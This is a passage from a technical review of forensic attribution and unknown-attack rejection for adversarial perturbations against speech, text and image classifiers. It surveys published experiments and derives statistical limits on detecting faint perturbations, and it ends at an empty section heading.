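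Chen and colleagues propose a stricter rule that tests an input against the class the classifier suggests. The input must be close to examples of that class, closer to them than to any other class, and have neighbours that mostly belong to it. The rule uses the lowest score on these conditions, so a good score on one cannot make up for a failure on another. It combines that score with a measure of how well the signature fits the known data as a whole.

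On the aircraft, the new rule accepted 7% of the high-confidence unknowns but also rejected 70% of the known aircraft. On the birds, it accepted 20% of the high-confidence unknowns and rejected 41% of the known birds. An investigator might tolerate rejecting this many known examples when a false attribution would be serious, but it would make an automated system that sorts attacks much less useful.

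Many new attacks are likely to be close variants of known ones, because modifying a published algorithm takes less effort than inventing one. High accuracy on known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will reject new ones. Guo and colleagues' network achieved a near-perfect score, but it only had to choose among FGSM, PGD and CW. That score does not show how the network would handle a fourth algorithm that differed from PGD in one component.

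## What tests on unseen attacks have found

The most direct tests of whether a system can recognize an unseen adversarial attack come from speech. DARPA's RED program funded two studies at Johns Hopkins University in which researchers attacked networks that identify people by voice, adding a faint noise (the perturbation δ) to recordings. They then trained a second system on some of the attacks and measured how well it rejected the others.

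### The first speech test

Speaker-recognition networks turn a recording into a short list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) trained such a network on attack labels instead of speaker labels, so that its list of numbers became an attack signature. The network analyses the sound in short frames, takes the mean and standard deviation of the results over the whole recording, and uses these to compute a signature of ten numbers and a score for each class.

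Villalba and colleagues used recordings of celebrities from YouTube and eight attacks: FGSM, its iterative version BIM, PGD with three norms (L1, L2 and L-infinity) and CW with three (L0, L2 and L-infinity). They drew the settings at random for each recording, with limits on δ that spanned a factor of 10,000, so the network could not learn one strength per attack. They kept only attacks that changed the speaker network's output from right to wrong.

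With all eight attacks in the training data and benign recordings as a ninth class, the network was right 90.2% of the time. It recognized 98.8% of benign recordings but only 42.7% of L2 PGD attacks, and it assigned 46.5% of those to L1 PGD. (The paper's text puts this confusion at 33%, which matches its results for a different task, speaker verification.)

Under the paper's update rule, both versions take steps that use only the gradient's signs, then shrink the result to fit the norm limit, which may be why they look alike. For example, shrinking (2, −2, 2, −2) to an L1 limit of 4 or an L2 limit of 2 gives (1, −1, 1, −1) in both cases. The patterns differ only to the extent that the entries have become unequal in size.

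The signatures depended on the type of system under attack. Accuracy was 84.6% on attacks against speaker verification, which checks whether a voice matches a claimed identity. It fell to 5% on attacks against a system that transcribes speech, and the network labelled about half of the attacked files benign. A new classifier trained on 20 signatures from each of five classes raised accuracy to 50%. A known algorithm can therefore look unfamiliar or benign when an attacker uses it against a new kind of system.

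To test unseen attacks, Villalba and colleagues retrained the network without the three CW attacks. They scored each input with a likelihood ratio:

LLR = −log [ (1/N) · Σᵢ P(z, Zᵢ | same) / P(z, Zᵢ | different) ]

Here z is the signature of the input, Zᵢ is the set of stored signatures for known class i, and N is the number of known classes. Each fraction divides the probability of the signatures if the input belongs to class i by their probability if it does not. If there are three known classes with fractions of 8, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 3 and the score is −1.1, which points to a known attack. Fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 average 0.2 and give a score of 1.6, which points to an unknown one.

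The probabilities come from PLDA (probabilistic linear discriminant analysis), another tool from speaker recognition. PLDA models each class as a bell-shaped cloud around a centre, and the centres as draws from one larger cloud. A speaker-recognition system can learn the larger cloud from thousands of voices, but this experiment had only six known classes (benign, two versions of FGSM and three of PGD). Six centres can differ from one another in at most five independent directions, and the signatures have ten dimensions. The training data therefore contained little information about where a new attack might fall.

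When every test recording carried an attack, the equal error rate (EER) for recognizing unknown attacks was 19%, which Villalba and colleagues called promising. When the test also included benign recordings, which the system should have accepted as known, the EER rose to 37.3%, compared with 50% for chance. The higher figure is closer to what an analyst would face without a reliable way to remove benign recordings first.

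Another experiment in the same study showed that attacks become harder to distinguish from benign speech as they get fainter. Villalba and colleagues trained a network to estimate the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which measures how much stronger the speech is than the perturbation δ. The scale is logarithmic, so at 20 decibels (dB) the speech has 10 times the amplitude of δ, and at 60 dB it has 1,000 times.

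| Signal-to-perturbation ratio | Labelled benign: attacks on speaker classification | Labelled benign: attacks on speaker verification |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 30 dB | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 40 dB | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 50 dB | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 60 dB | 20.3% | 28.9% |

The attribution network had trained on the algorithms that produced these attacks, so unfamiliarity does not explain its errors. The 60 dB row for speaker classification covers only 316 attacks, compared with 3,475 at 40 dB, because few perturbations that faint fooled the speaker network. When the attacks targeted transcription, the attribution network labelled 30% of those at 50 dB and 76% of those at 60 dB as benign.

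### AdvEst: removing the speech first

The second study, *AdvEst* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022), tested whether rejection improves when the signature network receives the perturbation, or the residual from a speech denoiser, instead of the whole recording.

The denoiser is a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a discriminator are trained against each other. The generator converts the attacked recording into a clean one, and the discriminator learns to tell that output from real clean speech. A further loss compares the output with the true clean recording in several frequency analyses. Joshi and colleagues trained one denoiser on all the attacks, for classifying known attacks, and another without CW, for the test on unknown ones. The signature network for that test had not trained on CW either, so the attack was new to both networks.

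They compared four conditions:

| Signature network trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on known attacks | Unknown-attack EER, benign inputs included | Unknown-attack EER, attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked recordings | Attacked recordings | 92.23% | 42.86% | 21.36% |
| True perturbations | True perturbations | 96.26% | 39.43% | 17.04% |
| Residuals | Residuals | 90.79% | 41.45% | 20.75% |
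| True perturbations | Residuals | 96.30% | 37.99% | 9.06% |

Only the last condition is both practical, since it needs the true perturbations only for training, and clearly better than using the recordings directly.

The 9.06% is surprising because it is much better than the 17.04% for true perturbations. Joshi and colleagues conjecture that the denoiser's weakness helps, because denoisers usually handle the kinds of noise they trained on better than other kinds. On a PGD recording, the residual would then be close to the true perturbation, and its signature would fall near the other PGD signatures. On a CW recording, the denoiser would make unusual mistakes that would push the signature away from every known class.

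The third condition fits this explanation. A signature network trained on residuals has already learned to handle the denoiser's errors, and its EER was only slightly better than that of the network given whole recordings. But Joshi and colleagues present the explanation as speculation and were still investigating it when they published. They did not report whether the denoiser's errors were larger or different on CW. If the conjecture is right, most of the improvement should disappear when the test is repeated with the denoiser trained on CW.

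If this is right, the system partly detects noise that the denoiser handles badly, which can come from sources other than an attack. A recording with unusual background sounds might produce the same kind of residual. A better denoiser could also make rejection worse.

Estimating the perturbation lowered the EER by 12.3 percentage points when every recording carried an attack, but by only 4.9 points when some were benign. The resulting EER of 37.99% is no better than the 37.3% that Villalba and colleagues had reported a year earlier. The improvement is only over the new baseline, which did worse than the 2021 system in both conditions. Neither study reports results from repeated training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

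Even with true perturbations as input, the EER was 39.43% when benign recordings were included. That condition doesn't use a denoiser, so denoising errors can't explain the result. The input also contains enough information to separate benign recordings from CW attacks, because the true δ of a benign recording is pure silence and a program could simply check for that. The problem must therefore lie in the signature network or the likelihood ratio, which suggests that better denoising alone will not solve it.

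An error rate of 38% would make the system almost useless as an alarm. If 100 of 10,000 recordings carried an unknown attack, the system would flag 62 of them and about 3,760 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in 62 would be correct.

### Limits of the speech results

Both studies held out a single family of attacks. Joshi and colleagues chose CW because it was the stealthiest of their attacks and less common than PGD. Its stealth makes CW hard to recognize when benign recordings are present, but it may be easy to recognize when they are absent, because FGSM and PGD leave different traces from CW. If the study had held out L2 PGD and kept L1 PGD as a known attack, the system would probably have accepted many of the unseen attacks as known, given how often the 2021 network confused the two. Neither study tested this, so the 9.06% error rate can't be assumed to hold for new attacks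 in general.

In image attribution, results have varied with the choice of unseen classes. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* made five random divisions of 27 image generators into 17 known and 10 unseen ones. It scored the results by the area under a curve that plots the open-set classification rate across thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.875, with a standard deviation of 0.037, and the best draw reached 0.918. The paper attributes these differences to the difficulty of each draw. The speech results come from only one division into known and unknown attacks, so there is no way to tell how typical they are.

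Both speech studies also discarded attacks that failed to fool the target. An investigator would still want to recognize a failed attack, since it may be an early attempt by someone who later succeeds. The faintest perturbations fail most often, so discarding failures removes many of the hardest cases from the test. Neither study included an adaptive attacker, who would shape the perturbation to mislead the attribution system.

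The most favourable figures, 19% and 9.06%, also rest on the assumption, stated in both papers, that a perfect detector has already removed every benign recording. They therefore measure only the second half of the task, after detection.

### Attacks on text

An attacker who targets a text classifier has to change whole characters or words. *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2022) describes one attack that makes a classifier label a negative review as positive by misspelling "amateurish" as "aateurish", and another that does so by replacing the word with "enthusiastic". A reader would notice the misspelling and would misunderstand the review after the replacement, so neither change is imperceptible in the sense used for images and sound.

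The work of Xie and colleagues, which RED also funded, covers twelve attacks on three classifiers and six collections of text, with about 1.5 million successful attacks in all. Their system uses three kinds of evidence besides a general numerical representation of the text:

- Surface features include the length of the text, its punctuation and any unusual characters.
- Language-model features measure how probable each word is in its context.
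- Target-model features record how the attacked classifier responds, including its internal activations and gradients.

Xie and colleagues tested unseen attacks by leaving one attack at a time out of the training data, then measuring how well the system distinguished that attack's output from clean text. They did this for three attacks aimed at one of the three classifiers. With clean and attacked texts weighted equally, accuracy averaged 82% for a linear model and 86% for an ensemble of decision trees, compared with 50% for guessing. Results for individual attacks and collections ranged from 66% to 98%.

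One of the three attacks, VIPER, replaces characters with others that look similar. Xie and colleagues found it easy to detect and label when it was in the training data. When they left it out, the decision trees averaged about 85%, no better than on the other two held-out attacks, even though those had been among the hardest to detect when included in training. A distinctive trace apparently helps less when the system has not been trained on it.

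This experiment tested only detection. The part of the system that names attacks has no "unknown" option. Xie and colleagues suggest that future work could place unknown attacks in a family tree by their similarity to known ones.

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the project, still defines the set of attacks as known and finite. It reports average accuracies of 91.7% for detecting an attack and 66.7% for naming it, compared with about 8% for guessing among the twelve classes. When people judged some of the altered texts, their labels indicated that the original meaning had survived in 81% of the attacks on abuse detectors but only 51% of those on sentiment classifiers. Text attacks are thus often far more visible than image attacks, but they are still difficult to name.

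### Attacks on images

Among image studies, *PRAT* (2023) comes closest to an open-set test. Its system was trained to identify attacks from attacked images, and in one experiment it assigned unseen attacks to the right family 57.2% of the time. Like the dictionary method of Thaker and colleagues, it could do this without detecting that an attack was new.

*PRAT* describes full open-set identification as unsolved because unseen perturbations are nearly imperceptible. It also notes that boundary attacks, which search for a perturbation by querying the model, do not always leave a specific pattern. An analyst may therefore struggle to identify such an attack even with examples of it in the training data.

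*Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* tested whether its denoiser could recover perturbations from attacks outside its training data, not whether it could recognize those attacks as new. Several recent systems only decide whether an image has been attacked, and they have performed much better on unseen attacks than the attribution systems have.

### Detectors that do not name the attack

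Generalization is easier for a detector because it can ignore the differences between attacks and learn only what adversarial perturbations have in common. A system that rejects unknown attacks must learn what distinguishes the known ones from everything else.

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, trained a detector with simulated perturbations. Their method starts from one real attack, FGSM:

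1. Attack 1,000 images with FGSM, collect the perturbations, and fit a multivariate bell curve to them.
2. For each batch of training images, randomly shift the centre and spread of this curve, and draw new noise from the result.
3. Build a mask for each image that confines the noise to sharp edges in the important parts of the picture.
4. Add the masked noise to half of the images in the batch.
5. Train a network to tell these images from the untouched half.

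The shifted curves are meant to cover the perturbations of attacks the detector has never seen. Wang and colleagues support this with a theorem that noise distributions with similar centres and spreads are close to one another. The theorem guarantees little, because it assumes the similarity the method depends on. A bell curve also poorly describes the change FGSM makes to a single pixel, which is almost always exactly +ε or −ε. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

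The main tests used ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 kinds of object, and mostly limited each pixel change to 4/255. The table shows the AUROC for telling attacked images from natural ones. It includes results for EPSAD, a slower detector based on a diffusion model.

| Unseen attack | Perturbation Forgery | EPSAD |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| AutoAttack | 0.994 | 1.000 |
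| CDA (generative network) | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| M3D (generative network) | 0.936 | 0.727 |
| Diff-Attack (diffusion model) | 0.922 | 0.470 |
| Diff-PGD (diffusion model) | 0.922 | 0.151 |

EPSAD was slightly better on most gradient attacks, but it took 397 seconds to process 100 images, compared with about 5 seconds for Perturbation Forgery. Perturbation Forgery led by a wide margin on three of the four generative attacks in the table. It also scored between 0.92 and nearly 1 on six attacks against face recognition, including visible ones such as stickers and printed glasses. When the attacker optimized the perturbation against both the classifier and the detector on CIFAR-10, Perturbation Forgery's AUROC was still between 0.90 and 0.92.

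The training data did not include these attacks, but the method's designers knew about them. Wang and colleagues added the masks because generative attacks concentrate their changes in detailed and prominent areas. Without the edge part of the mask, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.52 on Diff-Attack and to 0.55 on Diff-PGD, both close to chance. An attack that concentrates its changes elsewhere might cause a similar failure.

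*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD alone and tests it on CW, AutoAttack and two other attacks. It reports strong performance across three datasets, with the best results in most settings on AutoAttack, which includes variants of PGD. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* presents a detector that needs no attacked images for training. The detector combines several similarity scores from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, into one score that indicates whether an image has been attacked.

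### Could a detector supply the first stage?

A detector of this kind doesn't name attacks, but it could still do the job that the speech studies gave to a perfect detector. It would remove benign inputs, and the attribution system would then decide whether each remaining attack was known.

Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues at Johns Hopkins (2024), in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, trained a detector on residuals from four attacks, computed on four speaker networks. They then retrained it four times, leaving out a different attack each time, and measured how well it distinguished the omitted attack from benign speech.

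| Attack left out of training | EER on that attack |
|---|---|
| CW, L2 | 14.68% |
| PGD, L2 | 9.50% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 5.12% |
| FGSM | 4.46% |

With all four attacks in training, the overall EER was 8.89%. CW was again the hardest to separate from benign speech, which supports the view that it was a demanding choice for the earlier tests. The earlier figure of 14.68% may be too low because the detector reused a denoiser from the earlier work, and the paper does not specify whether that denoiser had been trained on CW.

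With an error rate of 14.68%, the detector is far from the perfect one that the favourable speech results assume. If 10,000 recordings included 9,800 benign ones, 100 with a known attack and 100 with an unseen CW attack, the detector would catch about 85 of the CW attacks but also pass on about 1,440 benign recordings. The attribution system would then receive at least seven benign recordings for every attack, but the 9.06% result applies only when it receives no benign recordings.

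A better detector would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the scores of natural and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to an EER of 5%, and an AUROC of 0.92 to about 16%. Even at 5%, the detector would flag 490 of the 9,800 benign inputs as attacks, more than twice the number of real attacks. A stricter threshold would flag fewer benign inputs but miss more attacks, probably the faintest ones.

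Errors in the detection and attribution stages may also be related. The benign inputs that a detector misclassifies as attacks are atypical, so an attribution system might reject them as unknown attacks. Multiplying the two published error rates would therefore not predict how the combined system performs. Measuring its performance requires running both stages on the same mixture of benign inputs, known attacks and unknown attacks.

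Alatawi combined the two stages for attacks on network-intrusion detectors. A detector flags the input, and a classifier then names the attack from a closed list. No published study appears to have combined a detector that generalizes to unseen attacks with an attribution system that rejects them, and tested the pair with benign inputs included. The speech tests, which allowed an "unknown" answer for held-out attacks and compared results with and without benign inputs, also appear to have no counterpart for images or text. An isolated experiment could exist under another description, because researchers in this area use inconsistent names for the task.

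## Why small perturbations defeat attribution and rejection

The size of a perturbation matters only relative to the error mixed in with it. Nicholson and Emanuele's classifier was right 99.4% of the time on true perturbations, including very faint ones, because its input contained no other error. An analyst must use a residual, which also contains reconstruction error, and that error does not shrink when the attacker uses a smaller perturbation. A simple statistical model shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the perturbation gets smaller.

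### Two patterns the analyst already knows

Suppose each value in the residual is the attacker's change plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The analyst knows that the residual contains one of two fixed perturbations, δ₁ or δ₂. The best rule is to choose whichever is closer to the residual, and it gives the wrong answer with probability

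Q(‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ / 2σ)

Here ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ is the L2 distance between the two perturbations, and Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed variable is more than z standard deviations above its mean, which is 50% for z = 0, 16% for z = 1 and 0.1% for z = 3. The formula divides the distance by 2σ because the errors only have to push the residual past the midpoint between the two perturbations.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 values. Suppose both perturbations change every value by ε = 1/255, one brightness level, but their signs differ at half of the values. If σ is 4/255, the errors are four times as strong as the perturbation. The formula still gives an error probability of Q(9.8), which is effectively zero, because weak evidence from many values adds up. If the perturbations change each value by a tenth of a brightness level, with the same σ, the error probability is still only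 16%.

If the attacker halves every perturbation, the distances between them halve too. A benign input has δ = 0, so shrinking the perturbations moves known and unknown attacks closer to benign inputs as well as to each other. Suppose a known attack, an unknown attack and a benign input all start 6σ apart. Even an analyst who knew all three patterns would confuse any two of them 0.1% of the time at full size, 7% at half size, 23% at a quarter and 38% at a tenth. This convergence may partly explain why the speech systems had error rates of about 40% when the test included benign recordings, but 9–21% when it didn't.

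### When the pattern changes with every image

Most attacks follow a gradient that differs from one photograph to the next, so the analyst has no fixed δ to compare with the residual. The system has to rely on statistics that an attack changes in a similar way on every image.

The simplest such statistic is the energy, the average of the squared residual values. It is σ² on average for a benign image and σ² + ε² for an attacked one, where ε is now the root-mean-square size of the perturbation. The energy of a benign image also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of σ²√(2/n). Dividing the shift by this spread gives the separation between benign and attacked images:

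d = √(n/2) · ε²/σ²

The equal error rate (EER) is about Q(d/2). Because the formula for the separation contains ε², halving the perturbation divides the separation by four, whereas it only halved the distance between fixed patterns. The table gives the results for n = 3,072 and σ = 4/255. The last two columns assume that σ² also varies between images, with a standard deviation of 10%.

| Perturbation size ε | Separation, same σ² in every image | EER | Separation, σ² varies by 10% | EER |
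|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9.80 | below 0.01% | 2.42 | 11% |
| 1/255 | 2.45 | 11% | 0.61 | 38% |
| 0.5/255 | 0.61 | 38% | 0.15 | 47% |

This is an illustrative calculation that assumes the errors are independent. In a real residual, neighbouring errors are similar, because a denoiser that blurs an edge blurs all of it. If the errors came in groups of four identical values, the energy test would have only 768 independent values to average, and the EER at ε = 1/255 would rise from 11% to 27%. A better test could use this similarity to predict each error from its neighbours and cancel part of it.

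Naming an attack can be much harder than noticing it. Suppose a rival to FGSM has the same root-mean-square size, but its changes follow a bell curve instead of sitting at +ε and −ε. The two attacks have the same energy, so the analyst has to compare the shapes of their histograms, which the errors have blurred. The most informative statistic then uses fourth powers, and the separation is about

√(n/6) · ε⁴/σ⁴

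At ε = 1/255, the separation is only 0.09, which gives an equal error rate (EER) of 48%. Lowering the EER to 11% would require combining evidence from several hundred such images. Halving the perturbation divides the separation by sixteen. This comparison ignores where the changes fall in the image, which often distinguishes attacks better than the histogram does.

The experiments of Goebel and colleagues show the same trend in real photographs. These are the results for their network that received raw pixels, on FGSM images computed with two source models:

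| Result | Change of 1 brightness level | Change of 3 levels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 attack identified correctly | 76% | 98% |
| VGG16 attack identified correctly | 70% | 85% |
| ResNet50 attack labelled unattacked | 3% | 0% |
| VGG16 attack labelled unattacked | 24% | 1% |

The network also made the opposite error, labelling 11% of the unattacked photographs as the faint VGG16 attack. The accuracy of their co-occurrence method changed less consistently with the size of the perturbation. As the perturbation grew, accuracy on the ResNet50 attack fell from 88% to 73%, but the average for the two source models rose from 56% to 67%.

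### A limit that more data cannot remove

A larger image helps little when σ² varies between images. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values, and the separation at ε = 1/255 would be 17 if σ² were the same in every image. With 10% variation in σ², it would be only 0.62, almost the same as for the small image. Averaging more pixels reduces the chance variation within an image, but it does not show whether the image's σ² was already high before any perturbation.

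Radio engineers face this problem when a receiver checks whether a frequency is in use. It has to distinguish a faint transmission from its own noise, whose level is never known exactly. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, call the resulting limit on the signal-to-noise ratio (here ε²/σ²) an "SNR wall". Below the wall, a detector cannot be reliable however long it runs.

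For the energy test, the wall follows from comparing two extreme cases. Suppose the true noise variance can be anywhere from σ²/u to uσ², where u measures the uncertainty. A noisy benign image can then have an energy of uσ², and a quiet attacked one can have an energy of only σ²/u + ε². If the benign figure is at least as high as the attacked one, no threshold classifies both correctly. That happens whenever

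ε²/σ² ≤ u − 1/u

With u = 1.1, the wall is 0.19. If σ is 4/255, the energy test is unreliable for any perturbation smaller than about 1.75/255. This calculation puts hard limits on σ², while the table uses a 10% standard deviation, but both describe the same problem.

Captain and Joshi (2017) derive walls of this form for radio receivers in *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector*. An uncertainty of one decibel, or u = 1.26, gives a wall of 0.46. They also find that raising the signal to a power other than two does not move the wall, so a different exponent would not help an image analyst either.

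Radio astronomers and others who measure faint radio noise with radiometers face the same limit. In lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the variance from finite sampling adds to the variance from instrument drift, just as chance variation adds to changes in σ² in the table. Taking more samples reduces only the sampling part. One remedy is to alternate the radiometer between the antenna and a calibrated source. For an image, the equivalent of that source would be the clean photograph, which is missing.

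The analyst can instead try to predict σ² from each image's content, since grass leaves a larger residual than sky. If the prediction were accurate to 1%, the EER at ε = 1/255 would fall from 38% to about 13%. But the analyst has only the attacked image, so the estimate of σ² may include some of the perturbation's energy, and subtracting that estimate would then remove part of the evidence.

Using the signal's structure, and not only its total energy, also helps up to a point. *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) tests detectors that use correlation in the received signal. They improved with more samples, while an energy detector with an uncertain noise level hardly improved. However, *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (Bollig, Disch and colleagues, 2016) proves that one detector of this kind also has an SNR wall if the correlation within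 the noise is uncertain. The errors in image residuals are correlated in ways that vary from photograph to photograph, so an attribution network that relies on spatial patterns may face a similar limit. No one appears to have measured that limit.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

The smallest perturbations come from attacks such as CW and DeepFool, which go only just far enough to change the model's answer. In terms of the total L2 size of the perturbation, E = ‖δ‖, the separation for the energy test is

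d = E² / (σ²√(2n))

The number of values n is now in the denominator, so the energy test gets weaker on a larger image if the same total change is enough to fool the model. The attacker can spread that change over more pixels. Four times as many pixels would halve the separation. A larger image therefore helps the analyst only if the perturbation per pixel doesn't shrink too much.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, compared minimal attacks with FGSM on ImageNet photographs. Steganalysis detects messages hidden in images or other media. In images, its methods look for slight disturbances in how neighbouring pixels relate. Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, first with a simple set of 686 measurements per image and then with a much richer set. The table shows the detectors'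 accuracy averaged over normal and attacked images. Guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | 686 measurements | 34,671 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 brightness levels | 97% | 99% |
| FGSM, 2 brightness levels | 95% | 98% |
| DeepFool | 85% | 95% |
| CW | 69% | 90% |

The ranking is consistent with the argument, although the attacks differ in pattern as well as size. The richer measurements recovered most of the lost accuracy on CW, so the images still contained evidence that the simpler measurements did not capture.

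Minimal attacks also make an attacker's settings hard to infer. Dotter and colleagues tested DeepFool with overshoot settings of 1%, 10% and 100%. The perturbations at 1% and 10% differ in size by only 9%, but the distance to the boundary can vary far more between photographs. An analyst who doesn't know that distance can't tell whether a perturbation is larger because the overshoot was set higher or because the boundary was farther away. This may be why their classifier did no better than chance at identifying the setting on CIFAR-10.

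### Rounding and compression

If the clean photograph has whole brightness values, saving the attacked version as an 8-bit file erases every change smaller than half a level. Suppose the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one-sixth of a level, roughly the size of the faintest perturbations in Nicholson and Emanuele's main test. Only changes larger than half a level, or three standard deviations, would survive. That is about 400 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 image. More would survive if real perturbations have more large values than a bell curve, which they may.

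Rounding a perturbation can stop it from fooling the model, so an attacker has to choose whole-number changes that still work. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) describes an extra step that makes this choice and can follow any attack. The perturbation in the saved image then depends on both that step and the original algorithm, so an attribution system trained on unrounded perturbations may not recognize it.

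Experiments can miss this loss if they pass attacked images from the attack program to the classifier without rounding them. The classifier then receives information that no investigator could recover from a saved file.

JPEG compression also erases part of the trace. Suppose it rounds the weight of a wave pattern to the nearest 10 and the attack has raised that weight by 1. If the original weights are spread evenly between multiples of 10, about one in ten crosses a rounding boundary and ends up 10 higher, while the rest round to the same value as they would have without the attack. The average change is still 1, so part of the evidence survives as rare, large jumps. If the photograph had already gone through the same compression before the attack, its weights would sit almost exactly on multiples of 10, and rounding would remove a change of 1 from nearly all of them.

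If a website compresses a photograph after someone attacks it, the compression can erase traces of the attack before the analyst sees the image. The JPEG method that Nicholson and Emanuele used would be especially affected, because compressing the image again at the same quality would change very little and leave an almost empty residual. A stronger setting would leave a larger residual but could not restore the erased traces.

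### An unknown attack has no template

For a known attack, the analyst can partly make up for the changing pattern by running the attack again on the reconstructed photograph, as in the matching procedure proposed for CDD-RED. The new perturbation is a rough template to compare with the residual. If its correlation with the true one is ρ, the separation from a benign image is

ρ · √n · ε/σ

For the small image with ε = 1/255 and σ = 4/255, a correlation of only 0.2 gives a separation of 2.77 and an EER of 8%. Halving the perturbation halves the separation instead of quartering it. Variation in σ² also does much less harm, because random errors are as likely to correlate positively with the template as negatively, whatever their strength.

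Liu and colleagues showed how much a rough template can help. They attacked the image themselves to estimate which pixels an attack was likely to change, using the CW algorithm for CW, and gave those pixels more weight. With the 686 measurements, this raised accuracy from 69% to 82% on CW and from 95% to 97% on the faintest FGSM attack, where there was less room to improve. A laboratory cannot estimate the changed pixels this way for an algorithm it has never seen.

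Without a template for the unseen attack, the analyst can only test whether the residual is unusually far from every known pattern. In the fixed-perturbation example, if an unknown attack lies 6σ from the nearest known one, an analyst who knew both patterns would confuse them 0.1% of the time. An analyst who knew only the nearest pattern would have to rely on the distance from it, which includes random errors in all 3,072 values. The separation would then be 36/√6144, or 0.46, giving an EER of 41%.

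Compressing the residual into a short signature could reduce this problem, because there is less random error in total across fewer numbers. But the signature is trained to separate known attacks, and an unknown attack may differ from them only in ways the signature doesn't capture. The unknown attack is then indistinguishable from a known one, however strong the unknown attack is.

An unfamiliar camera, an unusual fabric or a photo filter can also shift the residual as far as a faint new attack does. A template would help separate these cases, since a fabric is unlikely to match the gradient of an image classifier. Without a template, a system sensitive enough to reject the new attack will also reject some unusual photographs.

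### Invisible to people, measurable by machines

Software may still be able to detect an imperceptible perturbation. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) argued early on that adversarial detection should borrow from steganalysis and image forensics, where researchers had long worked on finding faint, deliberately hidden changes. Later results with stronger tools support this.

Bonnet and colleagues trained SRNet, a steganalysis network, on FGSM images and tested it on other attacks against the same classifier. With a threshold that flagged 5% of unattacked images, SRNet caught 93–95% of the images from each of four attacks, including CW. It caught 93.3% of the images from the faintest attack, a version of PGD whose perturbations had an average L2 norm of 84 brightness levels across 150,528 values. A perturbation of that size would alter about 7,000 values, fewer than 5% of the total, if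 each altered value moved by one level.

SRNet, a well-trained network, does much better than the worked case's energy test would on most photographs. With 10% variation in σ², the energy test would match SRNet only if the residual errors had a standard deviation of about 0.4 brightness levels. SRNet therefore probably uses the arrangement of the changes as well as their total energy.

SRNet was trained on FGSM attacks and detected CW attacks just as often, so it probably responds to something the two share, which does not help tell them apart. Its training attacks also targeted the same classifier used in the test, and Bonnet and colleagues did not test whether it could reject unfamiliar attacks.

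Even the detection results depend on image size. Liu and colleagues report that their method doesn't perform very well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. Both datasets are common in attribution experiments, so poor results on them may understate how well methods can work on full-size photographs.

### Large perturbations hidden in the image

A perturbation can also be invisible without being small. People notice changes in brightness more readily than changes in colour, and they overlook noise in foliage that they would see at once in a clear sky. An attacker can therefore hide larger changes in colour and in textured areas such as foliage.

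Whether a larger perturbation helps the analyst depends on how well a machine can predict the clean image where the perturbation falls. Foliage can hide larger perturbations, but its reconstruction error is also larger. A perturbation of 4 levels with errors of 16 has the same ratio of perturbation to error (ε/σ) as one of 1 level with errors of 4, so it is no easier to identify. Bonnet and colleagues found that larger changes can remain invisible yet be detected less often if they fall where the image is hard to predict.

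A perturbation in the colour channels can be easy to detect even if no one sees it, because a program measures a change in blue as precisely as one in brightness. But JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, which may erase the trace. A gradual change in colour across the whole image is harder to detect. Its L2 size can be large, but a denoiser will probably leave it in the reconstruction, as it would a change in lighting, so the residual will be almost empty.

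A small L2 or L-infinity limit makes attribution difficult only because it usually means a low ratio of perturbation to reconstruction error. A large perturbation can also have a low ratio.

### Pooling many inputs

An analyst can detect an attack more reliably when the attacker sends many images. In the worked case with ε = 1/255 and 10% variation in σ², one image gives an EER of 38%. If σ² varies independently from image to image, averaging the energy of 16 attacked images lowers the EER to 11%, and averaging 100 lowers it to about 0.1%. A universal perturbation is even easier to detect, because averaging the residuals gradually reveals the shared pattern, which the analyst can then use as a template.

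Pooling has two requirements that an investigation may not meet. The analyst must know which images belong together before attributing them, and enough of those images must carry the attack. If only 10 images in a pool of 100 carry it, the average shift is a tenth as large, which cancels the tenfold gain from averaging and returns the EER to 38%.

Averaging helps only if the errors also differ from image to image. If every photograph comes from the same unfamiliar camera, or the denoiser makes the same mistake on all of them, σ² is wrong by the same amount each time. Captain and Joshi found that combining several radio receivers still left a wall, because each receiver's noise level was still uncertain. With three receivers and uncertainties of 0.5 to 1 decibel, the walls were 0.23 to 0.33 when all three had to report a signal.

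### What Tramèr's reduction proves

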